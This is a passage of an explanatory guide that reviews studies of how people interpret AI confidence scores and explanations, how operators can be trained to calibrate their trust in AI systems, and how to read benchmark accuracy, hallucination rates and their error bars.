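Many chatbot answers come without a confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this with answers from three models that are now several generations old. Participants read an answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from output probabilities and did not show to participants.

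The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75% to 78%, compared with only 59% to 60% for the readers' estimates. The models therefore produced useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. Readers also overestimated how often the answers to multiple-choice questions were right.

Longer explanations made this worse by raising readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the AUROC of readers' estimates was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers with only a statement of the model's confidence.

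That experiment also varied whether the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used a system that chose its phrases this way, but the result suggests that plain words can carry some of the information in a confidence score.

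The wording used to express uncertainty can affect how much people rely on an AI answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

It matters more whether the phrases appear next to the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each move. In the versions described below, they could not see the board, so they had to rely on the AI's message alone.

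| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the piece added | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus doubt whenever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had asked for. The researchers knew which moves were wrong and added expressions of doubt to the messages for some of them. Participants then accepted far fewer wrong moves and nearly as many right ones as before.

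A real system can't tell for certain which of its answers are wrong, so it has to rely on its own uncertainty. In these recordings, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. When that confidence determined where expressions of doubt appeared, acceptance of right moves fell by 18 percentage points compared with the description alone, while acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 7. Participants would have made better decisions without the expressions of doubt. A company that wants its system to write "I'm not sure" should first use past answers to check that the phrase would appear mostly next to mistakes.

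### More detailed displays

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. The insurance system might be right about the policy's general terms but wrong about an exclusion for old pipes. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a colour behind each word, darker where the model was less certain. They could also open links or search the web.

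No display made participants' answers more accurate. They were right 66% of the time without uncertainty information and 62% to 65% of the time with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% without a display. When participants saw scores for each step, their odds of opening a link fell by more than half, and they also searched the web less. Perhaps the diagram of steps looked so thorough that checking seemed unnecessary.

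The experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the quality of the numbers, because the uncertainty came from different sources. The word colours showed the model's probabilities for its own words, while the other scores were estimates the model wrote. A word can have a low probability just because the model could have chosen a synonym. A reader may take pale colours behind a wrong dosage as confirmation of the dosage, when they show only that the wording was predictable.

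Other kinds of detail can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone. People can easily read agreement between these verdicts as a sign of confidence, although the verdicts are not confidence scores.

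Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 58% to 64%. The change came entirely from cars for which the two verdicts agreed. For these cars, people accepted 75% of the wrong advice, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed.

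Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Participants who saw separate verdicts and written explanations made the right decision 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They did better mainly because they followed the AI more, and it was usually right. If people accept 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by 2 points. A company testing a new display should therefore count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately.

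### Radiologists and AI probabilities

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the task, and professionals might use a score better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have various conditions, sometimes from the X-ray alone and sometimes with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

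The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves but made confident ones less accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

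Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. Giving the prediction too little weight would only have made the AI less helpful, but treating it as independent evidence can make people less accurate than they would have been without the AI.

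Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 30%. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. Because the evidence is the same, the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent counts the shadow twice. The shadow raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, multiplying them by about 3.9. Multiplying by the same factor again for the AI's prediction gives odds of about 1.65:1, or a 62% chance.

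The radiologist may then report a condition that the patient probably doesn't have. An operator makes the same mistake when they read an ambiguous clause, lean towards "covered", and then treat the AI's "covered, 70% confident" as separate confirmation, although the AI read only the same clause.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. That last group would be far larger if radiologists could learn to combine the prediction correctly with their own assessment. The AI in the experiment was based on a 2019 design, so with a newer one, even more cases might be best left to the AI alone.

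Other research also finds that people give AI predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiologists with participants in a separate experiment, and both groups held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate.

In hospitals, how often doctors accept an AI's findings can change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans with an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags at first and 12% by the second year, though individuals still ranged from rejecting half to accepting almost all. The radiologists may have learned to trust a reliable tool or become less careful,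 and we can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

### When people and the AI struggle with the same cases

Even when an operator understands a confidence score and the score identifies doubtful answers well, it may not improve decisions, because someone still has to find the right answer when the AI is unsure. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people sensibly accepted the AI's advice more often when its confidence was high. Their decisions got no better, because they also struggled with the cases in which its confidence was low.

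Suppose the insurance system answers 100 claims. It gives 80 answers high confidence and gets 72 of them right. It gives the other 20 low confidence and gets 10 right, for a total of 82. Two operators, who would each get 70 of the 100 claims right working alone, accept the high-confidence answers and decide the other 20 claims themselves.

| | Right alone on the 80 claims | Right alone on the 20 claims | Right with the AI, of 100 |
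|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 60 | 10 | 82 |
| Operator B | 54 | 16 | 88 |

Operator A adds nothing to the AI, while Operator B adds 6 right answers. Both are equally good overall, but B is better at the claims that the AI finds hard. In general:

gain in accuracy = share of low-confidence answers × (operator's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

For B, this is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06. The gain is negative for an operator who is less accurate than the AI on these claims.

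Steyvers and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, phrases that matched the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not help them choose better answers themselves. When participants rejected the model's answer and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

The skin images include one that both the AI and most participants got wrong, and one that most participants got right without the AI. The AI's lowest raw confidence, 64%, was in a wrong verdict that a harmless mole was cancer. The score was a fair warning, but 88% of participants had made the same mistake before they saw the verdict, and almost all of them kept to it. For another image, the AI was 94% confident that a melanoma was benign. On their own, 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer, but only 46% gave the right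 answer after they saw the AI's verdict. The high score gave them no reason to use what they knew.

These are only two images, but they show why a company should compare its operators' mistakes with the AI's before deciding who handles low-confidence answers. It can have operators judge a sample of past claims without seeing the AI's answers, then compare their accuracy with the AI's, separately for claims with high and low confidence scores. If operators do no better than the AI on the low-confidence claims, thinking harder about the same documents will probably not help. They are more likely to find the right answer with information the AI did not have, such as a plumber's report or a call to the customer, just as the radiologists did better when they could read the patient's history.

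## How to teach people when to believe an AI system's confidence

Researchers have tried four ways of teaching people how far to believe an AI system's confidence scores.

| Way of teaching | What learners do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | Judge many answers and find out each time whether the AI was right | Operators rarely get such feedback at work, and a good track record can make them accept a wrong answer |
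| Disclosure | Read that the AI's scores are too high or too low | Learners start to distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores |
| Capability guidance | Read what the AI and people are each good at | The guidance may be a guess, or describe an older model |
| General lesson on AI | Learn how language models work and why they make mistakes | Learners may reject right answers as well as wrong ones |

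### Practice with immediate feedback

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores within minutes if they find out after each answer whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether they had judged correctly. They did this 50 times in about nine minutes. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

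The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the AI. Every version was right half the time, but the scores followed different patterns.

| AI's scores | Best time to believe the AI | Correct judgments, first 10 rounds | Correct judgments, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
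| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. Reversed scores, where low confidence meant the AI was probably right, were much harder to learn to use. In that group, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Most of that 44% seem to have given up on using the score, when they should have read it in reverse.

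#### How the correction develops

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI whatever its score. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly the person responds to differences between scores. If c is the AI's stated confidence, the person's own estimate v of the chance that the answer is right follows from:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

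Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with a negative w believes low scores more than high ones. After each answer, the person compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both quantities:

new b = b + learning rate × (outcome − v)

new w = w + learning rate × (outcome − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The learning rates for b and w differ, and each also depends on whether the AI was right or wrong.

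Suppose a participant starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, close to the average. The AI gives an answer 70% confidence, and the participant estimates a 75% chance that it is right. The answer is wrong. With the average learning rates in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer), b drops to 0.25 and w to 0.57. The next time the AI reports 70%, the participant will estimate 68%. Over 50 rounds, b fell to −1.9 in this group and w rose to about 2.8. As a result, these participants' estimate of the chance that an answer with 50% confidence was right fell from about 65% to about 13%.

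#### Why real scores are harder to learn

The scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The AUROC works out at more than 99%, and someone who followed the best rule from the table would have been right 97% of the time. Language models typically have an AUROC of 70% to 85%. With scores like those in the same set-up, even the best rule would give correct judgments only about 64% to 77% of the time. Learners would keep meeting exceptions to any rule they worked out, so they would probably need far more than 50 rounds.

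Participants also couldn't judge the dots for themselves, while an operator can read the policy. The experiment was a single session, so it can't show whether people remember the correction a week later.

### When operators never learn the right answer

Li and Steyvers suggest that developers could accept some miscalibration if users can learn to correct for it. Users can only learn this if they find out when the AI was wrong, and they often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) list several reasons. People usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they can't spot its mistakes. The outcome may take months to become clear, or depend on many things besides the advice. Some questions never get a definite answer. At the insurance company, a customer whose claim the system wrongly refused may not complain.

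Jones and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one of their four experiments, 203 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued either for the right answer every time or the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Half the students saw the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

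| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed a model 48% of the time when it had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, students rated the always-wrong model as making more mistakes, but 89% still accepted its last answer, compared with 90% for the always-right model.

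Feedback also did some harm. After seeing the model be right four times, two thirds of students abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the model gave a wrong one. They had learned that the model was generally reliable, which doesn't help in spotting a case where it is wrong. A course for operators should therefore include examples of confident mistakes by a system that is usually right.

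Teachers can't assume that learners start out neutral about AI systems. In one experiment, people's trust in the models was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. In another, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin report that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel sure. This can badly mislead an operator who shares a misconception with the system, because the operator will take each shared mistake as a sign that the system is good. A company can create real feedback by fully investigating a small random sample of claims every month and showing operators the results.

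### Telling people that the scores are wrong

Telling operators that a system is overconfident and letting them adjust for it would be quicker. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

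In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 photographs without feedback and then judged 30 more. In the second, participants first read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. After each of the 10 practice photographs, they learned whether they had been right, and at the end they saw overall accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Disclosure and feedback | Noticed that the scores were off | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
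|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |

Few people noticed the miscalibration on their own, but most did once the researchers told them about it. Even then, their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Their average trust rating for the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before.

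The wording of the message may partly explain this. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Participants learned that the scores were too high but not by how much, and the 10 practice photographs contained only three AI mistakes, too few to estimate the gap. A more useful message might be "When this AI says 80%, it is right about 70 times in 100", which corrects the score and shows that the AI's answers are still worth considering. Li and colleagues did not test such a message.

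The experiments can't show what disclosure does by itself, because it always came with feedback and the participants with and without disclosure were in separate experiments. The benefit of calibrated scores is clearer. People gained about 12 points from the AI when its scores were calibrated and 6.5 to 8 points when they were not. A company that knows its system's scores are 10 points too high should correct them in the software rather than expect operators to subtract 10 themselves.

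### Explaining what the AI and the operator are each good at

Even with a correct confidence score, an operator still has to decide what to do when the score is low. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, tried to solve this problem with guidance on the capabilities of people and of the AI. One group received only the AI's recommendations, a second also saw a display of the AI's uncertainty, and a third received both along with the guidance.

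The uncertainty display alone did not improve people's decisions or their understanding of the AI, consistent with the display experiments described earlier. With the guidance added, people were better at relying on their own judgment when they should have, and the combined performance of person and AI improved somewhat.

Neither numeracy nor familiarity with the display format seemed to explain which participants did well. The difficulty and type of case mattered more. These analyses were exploratory and need confirming, but they suggest that a course in probability can't replace knowledge of where a particular system makes mistakes.

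For the insurance company, guidance might read: "The system is reliable on standard policy terms. It often overlooks exclusions in handwritten attachments, which reviewers usually notice. If its score is low and the claim has an attachment, go by your own reading." The company needs evidence for each of these sentences, which it could get by repeating the earlier comparison of operators and AI for each type of claim. If it guessed, it could encourage operators to trust themselves on claims where the system is better. A new model may read attachments well but make different mistakes, so the guidance needs the same regular checks as the scores.

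### General lessons about AI

Many organisations teach "AI literacy", meaning general knowledge of how AI systems work, their limits and how to use them sensibly. A very short lesson can do more harm than good. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text, on which students spent about four minutes, also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors.

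The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and chose whether to accept each solution. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% for those who had read only the introduction. But they also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%. Overall, they made the right choice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other group.

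The results are imprecise because the study had so few students. The lesson could have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. The evidence is stronger that it led students to reject more right solutions, but that increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They didn't clearly feel better informed about its limits, perhaps because they had already heard of them. They also spent no more time on their decisions.

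A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a two-hour workshop at a French school for students aged 13 to 15. The students learned how language models produce text and why they fail, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

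Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Students from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

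Students from the workshop accepted good prompts about as often as the others did (74% and 79%, a difference that could be due to chance), so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Several differences between the studies could explain why one lesson worked better than the other.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Four minutes of reading | Two hours, with group practice |
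| Students | 36, assigned at random | 116, assigned by class timetable |
| Test | Accept or reject a fixed solution | Question a chatbot and write an answer |
| Main measure | Acceptance of wrong and right solutions | Handling of incomplete prompts |

The practice is the most plausible explanation, because the workshop students rehearsed the behaviour the test measured, although on other subjects. But they may have been better at science to begin with, since the researchers could not assign students individually. The final group also did not include 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. A student who notices that a prompt is incomplete won't necessarily notice that a fluent, confident answer is wrong.

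A short text may still work if it describes when the system is likely to fail. Puppart and Aru describe an early test from 2021, in which Chiang and Yin warned people that an AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. People who read the warning relied less on wrong advice. They could apply it to particular cases, unlike "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which applies equally to every answer.

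Knowing more about AI doesn't guarantee better judgment. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more.

### Warnings next to the answer

A company can also build this teaching into the AI's answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of doing this in a study of 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning.

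To find out whether people relied more on the advice when it was good, the researchers divided the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the rate for unhelpful advice. If people accept 80% of the helpful advice and 50% of the unhelpful advice, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell the difference. By this measure, Puppart and Aru's longer text did slightly worse than the introduction alone, with a ratio of about 1.3 compared with 1.4.

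Only the plain reminder improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this success could be due to chance. On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people better at resisting bad advice, but also seemed to make them use less of the good advice. None of the three changes clearly improved accuracy. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears next to every answer.

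Asking people to be suspicious seems no better. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people advice on classifying images and gradually made the advice worse. Asking them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study.

### Judging one's own confidence

Operators also need to know how often they are right themselves, so they can decide between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose an operator feels 90% sure on difficult claims but is right 65% of the time. If the AI gives a conflicting answer that has a 75% chance of being right, the operator will reject it and usually be worse off.

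Forecasters practise this skill by giving probabilities for future events and receiving a score, such as the Brier score, once the outcomes are known. Cau and Spano (2025) tested a brief version of this practice for decisions made with AI in *Beyond Awareness*. In the first of two studies, 128 people made 20 predictions about other people's incomes, then learned whether each prediction was correct and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About 91% were overconfident.

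In the second study, 159 people went through similar training and then made 20 more predictions. The people who worked without AI improved in neither accuracy nor calibration. Those with an AI's help became more accurate, but mainly because they copied its answers and even its confidence. As with the AI's scores, knowing that their own confidence is too high is apparently not enough for people to correct it, at least after only 20 cases.

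### A practice session with 40 past cases

Feedback has the best evidence behind it, so the insurance company could build its training around past claims whose right answers it already knows. Suppose it chooses disputed water damage claims, on which the system does much worse than its overall error rate of 4%. The teacher draws 40 of them at random from the past year, because a selection of memorable mistakes would make the system look worse than it is. For each claim, the learner does the following:

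1. Read the claim without the AI's answer, then write down an answer and a percentage for how sure it is.
2. Look at the AI's answer and score, and decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or check further.
3. See the right answer immediately, and mark in a tally whether the AI was right.

After 40 claims, the tally might look like this:

| AI's score | Claims | Average score | AI right | Share right | 95% confidence interval |
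|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 16 | 95% | 14 | 88% | 64% to 97% |
| 80% to 89% | 12 | 85% | 8 | 67% | 39% to 86% |
| Below 80% | 12 | 70% | 6 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| All | 40 | 84.5% | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

#### What the learner can conclude

The system is very probably overconfident on disputed claims. Its average confidence score was 84.5%, but only 70% of its answers were right. If the scores were accurate, a result this poor would happen only about 1% of the time. Answers with higher scores still seem to be right more often, so the learner shouldn't ignore the scores.

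The size of the correction is much less certain. The system's confidence may exceed its actual success rate by as little as 3 percentage points or as much as 30, so a learner who subtracts 15 points from every score is treating a rough estimate as a fact.

Each row of the table is even weaker evidence on its own. An answer with a score of 87% belongs in the second row, where 8 of 12 were right, but the true success rate there could be as high as 86%, which is about what the system claims. To estimate that rate to within 5 points either way, the company would need roughly 200 to 350 answers in that row. In the top row, where scores average 95%, the system made two mistakes in 16 answers. A system that was right 95% of the time would make at least two mistakes in about one in five sets of 16 answers, so this result is only weak evidence that the scores are too high.

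Ten learners who work through the same 40 claims don't provide ten times the evidence about the AI, because they all see the same 12 mistakes. If the company wants to combine the learners' tallies, it should give each learner a different set of claims.

The learner can still use the tally to decide which claims to check. The earlier calculation showed that a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The observed error rate is above 5% in every row, so the learner should check all disputed water damage claims for now, including those with the highest scores. The session did not include simple claims, so the tally is no basis for applying the same rule to them.

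#### After a model update

When the company installs a new model, the tally still describes the old one. Operators who have practised well may be especially disadvantaged, because they will keep lowering scores that may now be accurate.

The company can run the same 40 claims through the new model before it goes live. Staff already know the right answers, so they can fill in a new tally within minutes. Suppose the new model gets 34 right, or 85%, with an average score of 85%. The two figures match, but the confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from 71% to 93%, so it could still be overconfident by 14 points. Forty cases can reveal a large miscalibration but can't prove that the model is well calibrated. Operators should therefore keep checking disputed claims until the new tally is much longer. They should also practise on claims they haven't seen, because they will remember some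 of the old answers.

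## How to read a benchmark score

The insurance company is deciding whether to replace its current model with a newer one. The main published evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, on which the newer model scores 83% and the current one 79%. A reader can ask what these scores are percentages of, how much could be due to chance, how often the model had to succeed to get credit, and whether the test resembles the job.

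### What is it a percentage of?

AA-Omniscience, from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge. Models answer from memory and are instructed to withhold an answer if they are unsure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only one other model knew more of the facts, though a reader might conclude from the rate that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong.

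The two measures have different reference classes, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + withheld answers)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 59% and an accuracy of 60% (an invented figure), and never gives partly right answers. Of 1,000 questions, it gets 600 right. Of the other 400, it gets 236 wrong (59%) and withholds an answer to 164. It therefore gives 836 answers, of which 28% are wrong. The table compares it with a more cautious model that has lower accuracy but a hallucination rate of 4%, the rate that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

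| Of 1,000 questions | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong | 236 | 20 |
| Withheld | 164 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 28% | 4% |

Which model is better depends on how much an error costs. If an undetected error costs €200 and an employee can answer a withheld question for €10, the bold model costs about €49,000 per 1,000 questions and the cautious one €8,800. The bold model would be cheaper only if an error cost less than about €15. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each error cancels out one right answer. The cautious model also scores higher on this measure, 48 to 36.

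A hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If the bold model correctly answered 100 of the questions it had left unanswered, it would still give 236 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 59% to 79% because the denominator excludes correctly answered questions. A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low rate, and one that left every question unanswered would score 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

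Even specialist publications can get the denominator of a hallucination rate wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

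Other developers measure "hallucination" differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, and compares two older models on another test of facts. The last two rows of this table are derived from OpenAI's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Withheld | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
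| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 54% | 76% |

A critic could truthfully report that 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers are wrong, while its developer reports an error rate of 26% because it includes the questions the model declined to answer in the total. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which guesses almost every time.

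An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or whole responses. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the individual claims made by an older model, o3, were wrong, but 22% of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. The 22% is the relevant figure for an operator who reads whole responses.

### How much could be chance?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample, which allows the usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion p measured on n questions:

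standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 86% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 83% to 89%. Halving that range would take four times as many questions.

Suppose the insurance company's benchmark also has 500 questions. The standard errors are 1.7 points for the newer model and 1.8 for the current one. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The gap would then be 4 points, give or take 4.9, so the models might be equally good.

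#### Compare the models question by question

Both models answered the same questions, however, and Miller recommends using this. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so part of the chance variation cancels out. The company needs to know how often only one of the models was right:

| | Current model right | Current model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model right | 380 | 35 |
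| Newer model wrong | 15 | 70 |

The models differ on 50 questions, of which the newer one got 35 right and the older one got 15. If they were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is now 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the newer model is very probably better on questions of this kind.

A quick check is whether the lead, here 20 questions, is more than twice the square root of the number of questions on which the models differ. They differ on 50, and twice √50 is about 14, so the lead passes. If they had differed on 150 questions and split them 85 to 65, the scores would still be 83% and 79%, but the lead would fail because twice √150 is about 24. A buyer can't tell from the two percentages which case applies and should ask the developer for the counts.

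Miller uses two invented models to show how a results table can mislead. The first leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, and the second leads by about 3 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual test. The second model seems better overall, but only the first model's lead in mathematics is too large to attribute to chance. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the coding test has 164.

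Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between two models. Asking each question several times also helps. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More repetitions can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

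#### Count the groups as well as the questions

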